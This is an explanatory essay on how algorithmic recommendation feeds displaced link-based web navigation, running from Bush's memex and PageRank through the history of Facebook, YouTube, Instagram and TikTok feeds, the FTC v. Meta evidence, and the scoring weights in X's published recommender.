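# How algorithmic recommendation replaced hyperlink navigation of the web, and what was lost

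## How did people find things on the web before feeds?

The World Wide Web is a system of documents on the internet, connected by hyperlinks. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, designed it at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where it went live in December 1990. For roughly its first two decades, people navigated it by clicking links that other people had written, returning to addresses they already knew, and using search engines that ranked pages largely by the links between them. Most online attention now goes to feeds, the continuously refilled lists of posts on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. Most feeds use a recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for a user based on predictions about that user.

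In 1994, researchers began recording what readers did on the web. Their logs only partly match how people who regret the change tend to picture the older web, with readers wandering from link to link across other people's sites.

### What a link is, and where the idea came from

A hyperlink, or link, is a reference that an author places on a web page to take readers to another page when they click it. In HTML, the language used to write web pages, a link consists of an address, which readers usually do not see, and the words they click on, called the anchor text. The author chooses the address, the words and where in the text to place the link.

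A writer on bicycle repair might end a paragraph about bent wheels with "a retired mechanic explains this better than I can", linking the words "explains this". Before clicking, the reader knows roughly what the other page is about and that the writer thinks well of it. If the sentence had been "here is how to ruin a wheel", the same link would have been a warning against the page's advice. Every reader sees the same link in the same place until the author edits the page.

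The idea of linking documents is older than the web. Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated American science during the Second World War, worried that researchers could no longer find what their colleagues had published. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) proposed the memex, a personal machine that would hold its owner's books, records and letters. The owner could link one item to another, so that either would call up the other, and join these links into "trails" that followed a line of thought through the collection. The owner could also copy a trail for a friend.

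Ted Nelson coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s and spent decades on a design for a worldwide version, Xanadu. According to The History of the Web, Xanadu put far more emphasis than the web does on tracing text to its original author, for credit and payment. Its links also ran both ways, so a reader of either document could see the connection. Traction Software's *Reinventing the Web* quotes a 2009 newspaper profile in which Nelson argued that two-way links, with small payments built in, might have saved much of the economic value of the printed word.

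Berners-Lee faced a more local problem at CERN, where people typically stayed for two years and took their knowledge of how things worked with them when they left. In *Information Management*, Berners-Lee (1989) rejected hierarchical filing because real subjects cut across the branches, and keywords because two people never choose the same ones. He proposed a "web" of linked notes, and required that existing systems be able to join up without central control.

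Meeting that requirement meant giving up a guarantee of earlier hypertext systems, which kept their links in a database so that when someone deleted a document, the links to it disappeared too. Berners-Lee (1996), in *The World Wide Web*, called dropping this guarantee the main compromise in the design, one that let authors link to a page without consulting anyone at the other end and so let the web grow. It also meant that links could break. According to Stanford University's *URLs and Links*, a set of course notes, hypertext researchers at first looked down on the web as a step backwards. In a Traction Software piece, one former sceptic admits to having thought the web's fragile one-way links would never catch on. Summer of Protocols' *Retrofitting the Web* still criticises web links for being brittle and one-way, and for conveying almost nothing about what the connection means.

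In exchange, authors could add a page or make a link without the approval of a central authority, and could link to anything on the web, as Berners-Lee (2010) wrote in *Long Live the Web*. In *Links and Law*, Berners-Lee (1997) treated the ability to refer to a document as part of free speech, and a clickable link as just a more efficient way to do so.

Because links were one-way, neither a page's owner nor its readers had a built-in way to learn who linked to it. To find out, somebody had to go through the whole web, page by page, and collect the links.

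### Directories, webrings, blogrolls, bookmarks and RSS

By about 2005 a reader had several ways to find pages, most of them made by hand. The oldest was the directory, a catalogue of sites that editors sorted by subject. Yahoo! started as one in 1994, and volunteers began building another, the Open Directory Project, in 1998. Directories covered popular topics well, but they were expensive to maintain, slow to improve, and unable to cover every obscure subject. Google's founders pointed out these limits as graduate students, when they were presenting their own competing search engine.

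Hobbyists had cheaper methods, including webrings and blogrolls. In a webring, sites on one subject each displayed a small panel with links to the next and previous sites, so a reader who kept clicking "next" would eventually return to the start. Whoever maintained the ring decided which sites could join. A blogroll was a list of links in the margin of a blog to other blogs its author read or recommended. Adding a name took no more than a minute, and a place on a well-known blogger's list was valuable to a new blog with no readers.

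Bookmarks are addresses that a reader saves in the browser. They were private until services such as Delicious, launched in 2003, let people publish them and look through each other's.

RSS, usually short for Really Simple Syndication, dealt with a different problem, which was having to check many sites for new entries. Netscape, the browser company, first released the format in 1999. A site uses it to publish a file listing its latest entries, each with a title, a link and often the full text. The reader gives the file's address to a program, such as Google Reader (which ran from 2005 until 2013), and the program regularly fetches the file and shows anything new. The site published the same file for everybody, the format made no predictions about what anyone would like, and subscribers alone chose which sites to include.

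All of these worked best for someone who already had a starting point. Otherwise, people used search engines, which were not very good in the mid-1990s. In 1996, Berners-Lee found them remarkably useful because they could find obscure documents quickly, but also "remarkably useless" because they matched words, took little account of quality, and returned a lot of junk.

### PageRank

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described a prototype search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They reported that in November 1997, only one of the top four commercial search engines returned its own search page among the first ten results for its own name. To improve on this, Google used the links between pages, which most engines ignored.

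PageRank, their measure of a page's importance, starts from the habit of judging academic papers by counting citations and changes it in two respects. A link from an important page counts for more than a link from an unimportant one. And a page divides its influence among all the links on it, so one link out of two is worth more than one out of two hundred. For a page A to which pages T1 to Tn link, the score is

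PR(A) = (1 − d)/N + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where N is the number of pages, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor that Brin and Page usually set to 0.85. (They printed the first term as 1 − d, without the division. That makes the scores add up to the number of pages instead of to one, as they intended, and leaves the order unchanged.)

Brin and Page explained the PageRank formula by imagining a "random surfer". On each page, the surfer follows a randomly chosen link with probability 0.85, and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

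Take a web of three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Each page gets 0.15/3 = 0.05 from the random jumps. The rest comes through links:

- PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
- PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
- PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × [PR(A)/2 + PR(B)]

Each score depends on the others, so you can find them by starting with equal scores, putting them into the right-hand sides, and repeating with the results until the scores stop changing.

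| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Settled | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C ranks first because both other pages link to it. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores nearly twice as much because C passes its whole contribution to A, while A splits its own between B and C. Brin and Page could run the same procedure on 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

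Now suppose A's author deletes the link to B. B is as good a page as before, but its score drops from 0.215 to 0.05, the minimum that the random jumps guarantee. B may not get even that score, because a search engine discovers pages by following links from pages it already has, and no page links to B any more.

Search depended on links even more because Google also used anchor text, the words of a link. It indexed those words under the page the link pointed to as well as the page they appeared on, because people linking to a page often described it more accurately than the page's own text did. Google indexed over 259 million of these descriptions from 24 million pages, and could use them to return pages it had never downloaded. So people who searched instead of following links still relied on what thousands of strangers had chosen to link to and the words they had used.

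Once search engines used links to rank pages, some people created links to manipulate the rankings. In 1998, Brin and Page already knew of numerous companies that manipulated search engines for profit. In 2008, the search engineer Greg Linden, in *Ranking using Indiana University's user traffic*, thought it almost certain that no search engine still used the original PageRank without layers of defences against link spam.

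### What readers did

The random surfer is a convenient fiction. To see how real people moved, researchers had to record them.

For *Characterizing Browsing Strategies in the World-Wide Web* (1995), Catledge and Pitkow modified Mosaic, then the leading graphical browser, to log every action. They recorded 31,134 navigation events from 107 staff and students at Georgia Tech's computing college over three weeks in August 1994. Clicks on links made up 52% of these events and the Back button 41%. Typed addresses and the "hotlist", Mosaic's name for bookmarks, made up 2% each.

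People usually followed links from a starting page, rarely going more than two layers deep before they came back and tried another link. They viewed about ten pages in a row on the same site, so most of these clicks must have stayed within one site. Many participants had turned their personal home pages into lists of interesting places and started from there. The web was small enough for this to work. In three weeks, 107 people visited 1,222 outside sites, about one in six of the web servers then thought to exist.

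A decade later, Weinreich, Obendorf and colleagues (2008), in *Not Quite the Average*, logged the browsing of 25 volunteers, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, for an average of 105 days each in 2004 and 2005. After removing advertisements and automatic reloads, they had 137,272 page visits. They also recalculated the results of the Georgia Tech study and of Tauscher and Greenberg's 1995–1996 study of 23 users to fit their own definitions, so the Georgia Tech figures in the table differ from the original ones.

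| Share of moves between pages (%) | Catledge and Pitkow, 1994 | Tauscher and Greenberg, 1995–96 | Weinreich and colleagues, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 45.7 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Back button | 35.7 | 31.7 | 14.3 |
| Typed address, bookmark or home button | 12.6 | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| Submitted form, including searches | not recorded | 4.4 | 15.3 |
| New window or tab | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| Reload, forward and other | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.1 |

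The share of links barely changed in ten years, and if anything the last figure is too low, because links opened some of the new windows. The Back button, however, lost more than half its share. Some readers had started keeping the old page open in another window. Others were using the web for shopping, travel booking and e-mail, where going back makes little sense.

Search had become a habit by then. Google was the most visited site for 11 of the 25 participants and in the top four for the rest, and 43% of all submitted forms involved a Google search. Those submissions made up between 6% and 7% of all moves, not counting clicks on the results. Weinreich and colleagues acknowledge that these 25 people, recruited from their own friends and coworkers, do not represent web users in general. Still, the figures for links are close across the three small groups.

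A much larger study suggests the opposite. Mark Meiss and colleagues at Indiana University published *Ranking Web Sites with Real User Traffic* in 2008, and Meiss (2010), a doctoral thesis, gives the details. According to Indiana University's *Click Dataset*, they copied web requests passing through the university's connection to the outside world, which served about 100,000 people, and did not record who sent them. A browser normally reports the page where the user clicked, called the "referrer", so the researchers could tell where each visit came from. Between September 2006 and May 2007, they gathered 907 million page requests that appeared to come from people rather than automated programs.

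Of these, 54.0% had no referrer. Another 40.4% came from ordinary web pages, 4.9% from search engines and 0.6% from web-based e-mail. A request can lack a referrer because the user typed the address, used a bookmark, opened the browser's start page or followed a link in an e-mail program. Software can also hide the referrer, as several people suggested under Linden's post about the study. Someone replying there for the research team said such cases were a small fraction.

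The 54% figure is hard to reconcile with the 9.4% that Weinreich and colleagues found for typed addresses, bookmarks and home buttons. Part of the gap comes from differences in method. Pressing Back often loads a stored copy of a page without sending a request, so traffic records collected at a university's network border miss it. When the German and Dutch participants opened the browser from another program, this was counted under new windows. The Indiana team also had to guess from the form of an address whether a request was for a real page. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The safest reading is that links accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of moves in every study, and that much of the rest was people returning to places they knew. Meiss found that almost a third of requests went from the same sites to the same sites every hour of every day.

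The 4.9% figure for search is a minimum, because it covers only the first click from a results page and everything the reader did after that counts as ordinary link-following. Those first clicks made up 21.2% of all the distinct connections between sites, which suggests that people used search to reach sites they did not usually visit.

Meiss also tested the random surfer by comparing PageRank's ordering of sites with their actual traffic. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the agreement was below 0.2 for roughly the million busiest sites. Giving the surfer realistic odds of choosing each link raised it only a little. The mismatch came mostly from the jumps, because people who stop following links start again disproportionately from a few very popular sites rather than from a random one. Linden wondered whether link spam had distorted the comparison, but that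 seems unlikely because Meiss worked with links that people had actually clicked. Brin and Page built PageRank to put search results in a useful order, and it can do that without predicting where people spend their time.

### Three kinds of feed

An RSS reader already looked much like a feed. It collected new posts in one list, so people no longer had to visit each site to find them. Social platforms adopted this layout, then changed who decided what appeared in the list.

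Suppose a user follows 200 accounts that together publish 600 posts a day, but has time to read only 60. A chronological feed shows the posts from those accounts, newest first. If the user checks it in the evening, the evening's posts are at the top and the morning's are far down the list. This rule is crude and favours accounts that post often, but the user can understand it and change the result by following or unfollowing accounts.

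In a ranked feed from followed accounts, the platform keeps the same 600 posts but lets software order them. The software scores each post by predicting how the user will respond to it, with a like, a reply or a long look, and puts the highest scores first. The user still chooses which accounts to follow, but has time for only a tenth of the posts, so the order largely determines what they see. A friend whose posts score low can disappear from the user's view even though the user still follows them.

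When a ranked feed includes unconnected content, users no longer choose the pool of posts it draws from. The software also considers posts from accounts they do not follow, potentially millions of them, and treats each follow as one more piece of evidence about their taste. TikTok's main feed works this way, so a new user who follows nobody still sees videos immediately.

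## When and why did feeds take over?

Feeds spread across the large platforms between 2006 and about 2021, but the shift from chronological order to ranking was not steady. In about three years, Facebook went from a feed selected by software to a nearly chronological list and back to ranking.

### Facebook's News Feed

Before September 2006, Facebook was a collection of profile pages, and people navigated it much like the rest of the web. They clicked on one friend's profile after another and, according to Fortune (2016), tried to remember what had been there last time. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, recalled that people who put something on their profile had no guarantee that anyone would see it.

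Facebook switched on News Feed late on the night of September 5, 2006, after about nine months of work. The feature put friends' updates together on one page. Facebook had only about 10 million active users at the time, according to ETCentric's *Facebook*, a piece on the feature's first seven years. The product manager Ruchi Sanghvi wrote in the announcement that users would now know "when your crush is single again".

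Many users hated the News Feed. Arrington (2006), in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies*, passed on a reader's count that a protest group had reached nearly 100,000 members in less than a day, which would be about 1% of all users. They mainly complained about privacy, because the feed announced things that friends previously had to look for. Facebook (2006) responded on September 8 with controls over what information went into the feeds but, as Privacy International notes in *Facebook introduces News Feed*, did not let anyone switch the feeds off. Facebook kept the feature because its own data showed people using the site more than before, according to Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook’s News Feed is 10*.

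Facebook's original News Feed showed a selection of friends' most interesting activity. According to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign*, a series of changes in 2008 and early 2009 turned it into a purely real-time stream. In October 2009, the company reversed course and split the home page into two views. In *Simplifying the Stream* (2009), Facebook told developers that an algorithm would pick popular content for News Feed, partly by counting likes and comments, while Live Feed would show recent stories from a large number of friends. The ranked view became the default, as The Next Web reported in *Facebook launches new homepage feed* (2009). By default, even Live Feed covered only the 250 or so friends and pages that the user interacted with most.

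In September 2011, Facebook put everything into a single stream with the most interesting stories at the top. *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit* (Tonkelowitz, 2011) compared it to a personal newspaper. People returning after a week would see top stories first, while those who had already visited several times that day would see recent ones. Tonkelowitz also wrote that updates had until then slid down the page in chronological order, which is hard to reconcile with the 2009 announcement unless the remark referred only to the chronological view.

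### YouTube's watch time and the end of Google Reader

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to get as many views as possible. That rewarded videos with enticing thumbnails, even if people clicked on them and gave up a few seconds later. In March 2012, YouTube changed its suggestions to favour watch time, the minutes people spend watching, and in October it announced the same change for search. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to a Business Insider article that VideoNuze reprinted. One of YouTube's engineering directors remembered that everyone was distressed.

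The company had expected the drop, and watch time rose immediately. In a post explaining the change, YouTube told uploaders that shortening their videos so that more viewers reached the end would not help them. The measure was how much a video contributed to a longer viewing session on YouTube, including whatever the viewer watched next. A video that sent its viewers to a good article on another site would do badly on that measure.

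Google, YouTube's owner, closed its RSS reader the following year. *A second spring of cleaning* (Hölzle, 2013) announced on March 13 that Google Reader would shut on July 1. The announcement was fifth of eight items, between a plug-in for Microsoft Office and an app for BlackBerry phones. Hölzle, a senior vice president, wrote that Reader had a loyal following but that usage had declined over the years, and gave no figures.

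A former Reader product manager gave a different explanation, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Google Reader PM on Why is Google killing Google Reader* (2013). Google had threatened at least three times, in 2008, 2009 and 2010, to move Reader's staff to new social products. The last of these was Google+, its competitor to Facebook, after which Google left Reader in maintenance. 9to5Google's *An interesting look back at why Google Reader was killed 10 years* (2023) reports that some of the original developers had wanted to turn Reader itself into a social network, with discussions, photos, videos and podcasts.

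The decline in Google Reader's usage is weak evidence that people had tired of choosing their own sources, because Google had stopped improving it years earlier. People were moving to social media anyway. In *Google closes book on Reader news story service* (2013), the analyst Rob Enderle observed that most content was by then tied to a particular platform. The closure did not end RSS. Users could export their subscriptions to another program, and Downes, who has published with RSS since its early days, still finds most things through it. He also doubts an insider's claim that Reader's 30 million users were too few for Google to bother with.

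### Twitter, Instagram and TikTok

Twitter kept its timeline chronological until 2016, and its first ranked version was mild. In February, it announced an optional feature for people returning after a while away, which put the tweets they were most likely to care about at the top and the rest below in the usual order. All the tweets still came from accounts the user followed. Twitter turned the feature on for everyone over the next few weeks, and longtime users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. A year later, Slate's *Twitter's New Order* (2017) described the effects as so subtle that casual users had hardly noticed them.

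Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012, announced on March 15, 2016 that it would soon order posts by how likely users were to be interested, their relationship with the person posting, and the post's timeliness. In *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016), the company told users that they missed 70% of their feeds on average and promised that "all the posts will still be there". Owen (2016) reported for Harvard's Nieman Lab that the new order had reached all users by June 7.

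All these feeds still drew mainly on accounts that the user had chosen. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, could fill a feed without the user choosing any accounts. People spend more than 70% of their time on the app in its main feed, the "For You" page, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025).

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, copied the format as Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. YouTube made its own version, Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that the three were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". TikTok also copied Facebook and Instagram by encouraging people to import their friends from both and message them.

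### How far it has gone

The court needed to know what people do on these apps because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the US agencies that enforce competition law, had accused Meta of monopolising apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that its apps were no longer mainly for that, and won. The opinion gives these figures for Americans:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
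| Share of time spent on friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | down by almost a quarter | down by more than a third |
| Friends' original posts as a share of posts in the main feed | under 15% | 5% |
| Change over two years in the share of time spent on Reels | more than doubled | more than tripled |

Working backwards, friends' content must have taken up about 22% of time on Facebook and at least 10% on Instagram at the start of 2023, so most of the fall in its share had happened before then. A second Meta calculation puts friends' posts at 25% of the Facebook feed. That figure may be higher because it includes content that friends reshared.

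The other 83% of time on Facebook includes time spent on newspapers, celebrities and other accounts that the user follows but would not call friends, so not all of it goes to unconnected content. The court did find that short videos from strangers had replaced most of what friends used to supply. Meta produced these figures, and low ones helped its defence. But the FTC put in evidence internal presentations, written by Meta's staff for each other, that describe the same decline.

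The shift has been less dramatic for news. The Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. On average across these markets, 54% got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Social media and video networks ranked first for the first time.

Platforms took the lead as a source of news mostly because television and news sites declined. Since 2020, television has lost 13 percentage points and news sites and apps have lost 12, while use of platforms for news has stayed largely stable, despite a rise of three points in the latest year. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) recommends thinking of the change "more as a drift rather than a shift". Many people use several of these sources, so a lead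 of three points doesn't mean that most people have left news sites. About 12% now get news only from social media and video networks, twice the share in 2020.

The survey also doesn't separate ranked feeds from other uses of a platform. Someone who reads a newspaper's posts on Facebook counts as getting news from social media, whether or not they chose to follow the newspaper. And platforms control how much news they show. Meta announced in 2025 that it would show more news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably explains part of the latest rise.

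### Why the platforms did it

The reason companies gave most often was that people had more posts than they could read. The figures support this, and with so many posts, people would miss most of them whatever the order. In 2013, Facebook's manager for News Feed ranking said the median user had 1,500 potential stories a day, of which the software showed about 300, as Scientific American reported in *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. Three years later, Instagram users were sharing 80 million photos a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*.

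That is a good argument for sorting posts, but not necessarily for having Facebook do it. Facebook already let users group friends into lists, and had announced improvements to that tool a week before the 2011 redesign. Overload also can't explain why Meta added unconnected content, which brought millions more candidates to a feed that was supposedly too full already. By the time Meta made that change, Instagram was running out of posts from friends and family to show, according to an internal presentation.

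Smartphones better explain this later change, and the court put them first among six causes. The share of Americans who owned one rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. People with phones kept up with close friends in group chats, so they had less reason to post for a large circle of acquaintances. Faster and cheaper mobile data let them watch video anywhere. The court's other causes were better recommendation software, outdated friend lists, competition from TikTok, and a growing reluctance to post in public.

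But phones were not the original cause of ranking. Facebook was selecting stories in 2006 and made ranking the default again in 2009, when most of its American users can't have had a smartphone. Google also mentioned the spread of new devices when it closed Reader, although an RSS reader works well on a phone.

Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube were free to use and sold advertisements, so each extra minute of use was worth money to them. In 2009, eWeek's *Facebook Offers Real-Time, Highlight Reel News Feed for the Homepage* interpreted the ranked feed as a way to keep people on the site longer and show them more advertising. Twitter's advertisers had complained that their tweets got lost in the chronological timeline, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To keep the network growing, Twitter revamps people's timelines*. YouTube listed more revenue for its partners among the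 benefits of watch time. Meta's advertising revenue reached $161 billion in 2024.

Platforms don't always fill the feed with whatever earns the most per minute. Meta shows fewer advertisements on Reels than elsewhere, and the court found that the move to Reels was costing it revenue in the short term. Meta accepted the loss because TikTok was taking its users, especially young adults. Advertising explains why the platforms compete for users' time, but they learned only from TikTok's success that strangers' videos were a good way to get it.

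### What the companies' experiments found

Companies also kept ranked feeds because their own measurements showed that people with these feeds were more active, though some of the measurements are much better than others. When Twitter announced its new timeline, it reported that people who used it tweeted and retweeted more. But only people who had switched it on were using it then, and they may well have been keener users to begin with. In a statement quoted in iPhone in Canada's *You Will Now See the Instagram Moments You Care About First*, Instagram said it had given its new order to "a portion of the community" and found that they liked and commented more. This is decent evidence if Instagram picked those users at random, but it didn't mention in the statement how it picked them or how large the effect was.

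In the strongest test, Meta gave Reels to most Instagram users and withheld them from a control group. People with Reels spent almost 50% more time on Instagram, opened the app over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that nothing else had ever had a comparable effect. A similar test on Facebook gave similar results. On Instagram, the figures imply that each visit lasted roughly a third longer, so most of the extra time came from people staying longer once they had opened the app.

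This shows that Reels hold people's attention, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the recommender, because Reels differ from the older feed in several ways: they are videos, they are short, and they come from strangers.

In another experiment, Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time on the site hardly changed in either group, and the court took this as a sign that people don't really want more posts from friends. That is a lot to conclude from such a small change. If friends' posts made up 15% of the feed at the time, the experiment moved them to 18% or 12%, a difference of three posts in every hundred, which people probably didn't notice. Facebook didn't test a feed made up mostly of friends' posts.

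### Preference or default?

The FTC cited surveys in which users said they wanted to see more from their friends. The court gave more weight to what users did, and concluded that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. It also could not believe that anyone would prefer the Facebook and Instagram of ten years earlier.

Time spent is an unreliable measure of what people want, although the court may be right about most users. YouTube once used clicks as its measure, but dropped them when it realised that people were clicking on videos they didn't enjoy. It then assumed that people who watched for longer were happier. That is more plausible, but people also stay up late watching things they later wish they hadn't.

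Few people turned ranking off, which is further evidence that they preferred it. Twitter called its opt-out rate of about 2% "extremely low" in its first-quarter statement for 2016, and VentureBeat reported that Twitter's chief executive later clarified that the rate was below 2%. But the setting was several submenus deep, according to Fox Business' *1 Weird New Metric Twitter Investors Should Watch*, and Instagram offered no way to turn ranking off. Facebook's setting was also hard to find. Rao (2016) cites a University of Illinois study in which 60% of Facebook users did not realise that the company filtered their feed, so they can hardly have chosen a ranked one.

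To learn whether users prefer a ranked feed or just stick with the default, a platform would have to vary the default. It could give a random half of its users a ranked feed and the other half a chronological one, tell everyone about both, and put the switch between them at the top of the screen.

| Still on the feed they started with | Ranked at first | Chronological at first | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
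| Outcome A | 98% | 98% | People keep whatever they get |
| Outcome B | 98% | 30% | Most people prefer ranking |
| Outcome C | 40% | 95% | Most people prefer chronological order |

Twitter's 2% opt-out rate fits both A and B, since it covers only people who started with ranking. For a few weeks in early 2016, the new timeline was off unless people switched it on. The share who did so would have been a useful, if partial, comparison, but the company reported only the opt-out rate in its quarterly statement. In a later experiment on X (formerly Twitter), 76% of participants began on the default ranked feed and about a quarter did not, which hints that the buried setting mattered. The platform had changed a great deal by then, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

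A better test would have people use each feed for a month and then choose, with neither one preselected. Even that test would be incomplete, because how useful a chronological feed is depends on what other people post. The court attributed the shortage of friends' posts largely to friends posting less than they used to, and Instagram's own analysts thought its ranking was unlikely to be responsible for the shrinking share of friends' posts in the feed. But the court also held that recommended video and the other changes had helped to discourage public posting. If so, a user who switches to a chronological feed today sees few posts from friends partly because everyone else's feed has changed. To find out whether people would prefer the older arrangement, an experimenter would have to switch whole groups of friends to chronological feeds together and see whether they started posting again.

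## How does a recommender decide what a person sees?

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommender, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Its main feed, "For You", is therefore the best place to see what happens between refreshing a feed and new posts appearing. The company first released code in March 2023, when it was still Twitter. It published a rebuilt system in January 2026 and has updated the public version many times since, most recently around the start of December. Other platforms differ in the details, but most large recommenders gather candidate posts, predict how the user will respond to each, turn the predictions into a score, and then adjust the resulting list.

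### Gathering the candidates

When a user refreshes their feed, the recommender first retrieves the accounts they follow and the posts they have recently liked, replied to or shared. X (2026) lists two main sources of posts in its description of the May 2026 release. Thunder keeps recent posts from all users in memory and returns those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix searches all of X for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Together they supply a few thousand candidate posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August.

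Phoenix has to search millions of posts in a fraction of a second, so it can't analyze each one closely. It matches people to posts with a quick method that grew out of an older technique, collaborative filtering.

Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from the behaviour of others. Suppose Ana and Ben have both liked a post about sourdough and another about canal boats, and Ana has also liked a video about sharpening knives. Software can predict that Ben would probably like the video because his likes overlap with Ana's, even if it has no information about bread, boats or knives. The method works well when many people have responded to the same things. It fails for a new post that nobody has responded to, and for a new user who hasn't responded to anything.

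Modern recommenders do something similar with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a user or a post, a bit like coordinates on a map. To see how well a user and a post match, the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. With lists of only two numbers:

- Ben is (0.9, 0.1)
- the knife video is (0.8, 0.2), so the match is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74
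- a post about tax law is (0.1, 0.9), so the match is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them a little at a time, so that matches come out higher for posts people responded to and lower for posts they ignored. Nobody decides what each number means. One may end up tracking an interest in cooking, but most don't correspond to anything a person could name. The small demonstration model that X released in May uses lists of 256 numbers.

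Phoenix uses one neural network to produce a list of numbers for the user and another to produce one for each post, then retrieves the posts whose lists best match the user's. JOPR found that the user's list combines recent activity with a longer-lasting representation of that user. Someone who suddenly starts liking different things will therefore get different candidate posts, but the longer-lasting representation will still affect which ones.

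Before scoring anything, the software discards duplicates, the user's own posts, posts they have already seen, and posts with muted words or from muted accounts. It also discards old posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the limit as 48 hours, although JOPR found that it varies with where the post came from. Either way, the feed draws on very recent posts, whereas a link can lead to a page from 1998.

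### Predicting what the user will do

A second Phoenix model, which requires more computation, then processes the remaining candidates. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from one of the models for its chatbot, Grok. By JOPR's count, it makes about sixty predictions for each post. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying, following its author, opening a link, muting the author or reporting the post. Others are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post.

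None of the sixty predictions is about whether the post is true, important or well made. Those qualities count only to the extent that they change what people do.

The model assesses each candidate post separately, so its predictions for a post don't depend on the other posts in the batch. This lets X reuse the scores. JOPR found that the system keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, which explains why someone who refreshes twice in a row often gets much the same feed.

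### From EdgeRank to a sum of predictions

Sixty predictions don't make an order. The software needs one number per post, and platforms have been calculating such numbers for a long time. In 2010, Facebook explained to developers how its News Feed did it, with a formula called EdgeRank:

score = sum, over all edges, of affinity × content weight × time decay

An "edge" was anything a person did to an item, such as posting, liking or commenting on it. Affinity estimated how close the viewer was to that person from how often they had interacted. The content weight depended on the type of action, so a comment could count for more than a like. Time decay made older actions count for less.

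Suppose a close friend posted a photo a few hours ago and an acquaintance has just commented on it. With made-up values, the friend's post contributes 0.8 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.2 and the comment contributes 0.2 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the photo scores 1.56. A user could roughly understand that the photo is near the top because a good friend posted it and somebody commented.

The modern form looks similar:

score = sum, over all actions, of weight × predicted probability of that action

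EdgeRank and the newer formula both add up scores using weights that the company chooses. EdgeRank counted actions people had already taken, while the newer formula uses predictions of what the viewer might do next. Friendship, freshness and subject matter affect the newer score only through those predictions.

These are some of the weights in X's August 2026 release, as Antipov and JOPR report them:

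| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's address to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

The formula multiplies each weight by the probability that this particular viewer will take the action. It doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to noticeably affect the score. If a user has a 2% chance of liking a post and a 0.002% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.01 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.005. X added a comment to the code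 on August 14 to correct people who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today had made a similar mistake, describing the weights as points per action.

### What has changed since 2023

*X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the 2023 recommender as using hundreds of hand-designed signals, spread over many services that different teams had built over a decade. X now says it has removed all of those signals and lets the transformer learn what matters from people's past actions. The article also lists SimClusters, an older tool for finding posts from strangers, among the parts X had dropped, but Antipov found it still supplying candidate posts in the August code.

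The weights have also changed. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counted 27 times as much. By August 2026, the ratio had fallen to 10. The exception is for two people who follow each other, whose original posts get a reply weight of 20. This favours conversation more than friendship, because the extra weight adds little to a friend's post if the model predicts that a reply is unlikely.

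NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported a different ratio for 2023, with a reply worth 27 reposts, which would make it worth 54 likes. Both ratios may be right, because Twitter had already changed the weights file once since releasing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

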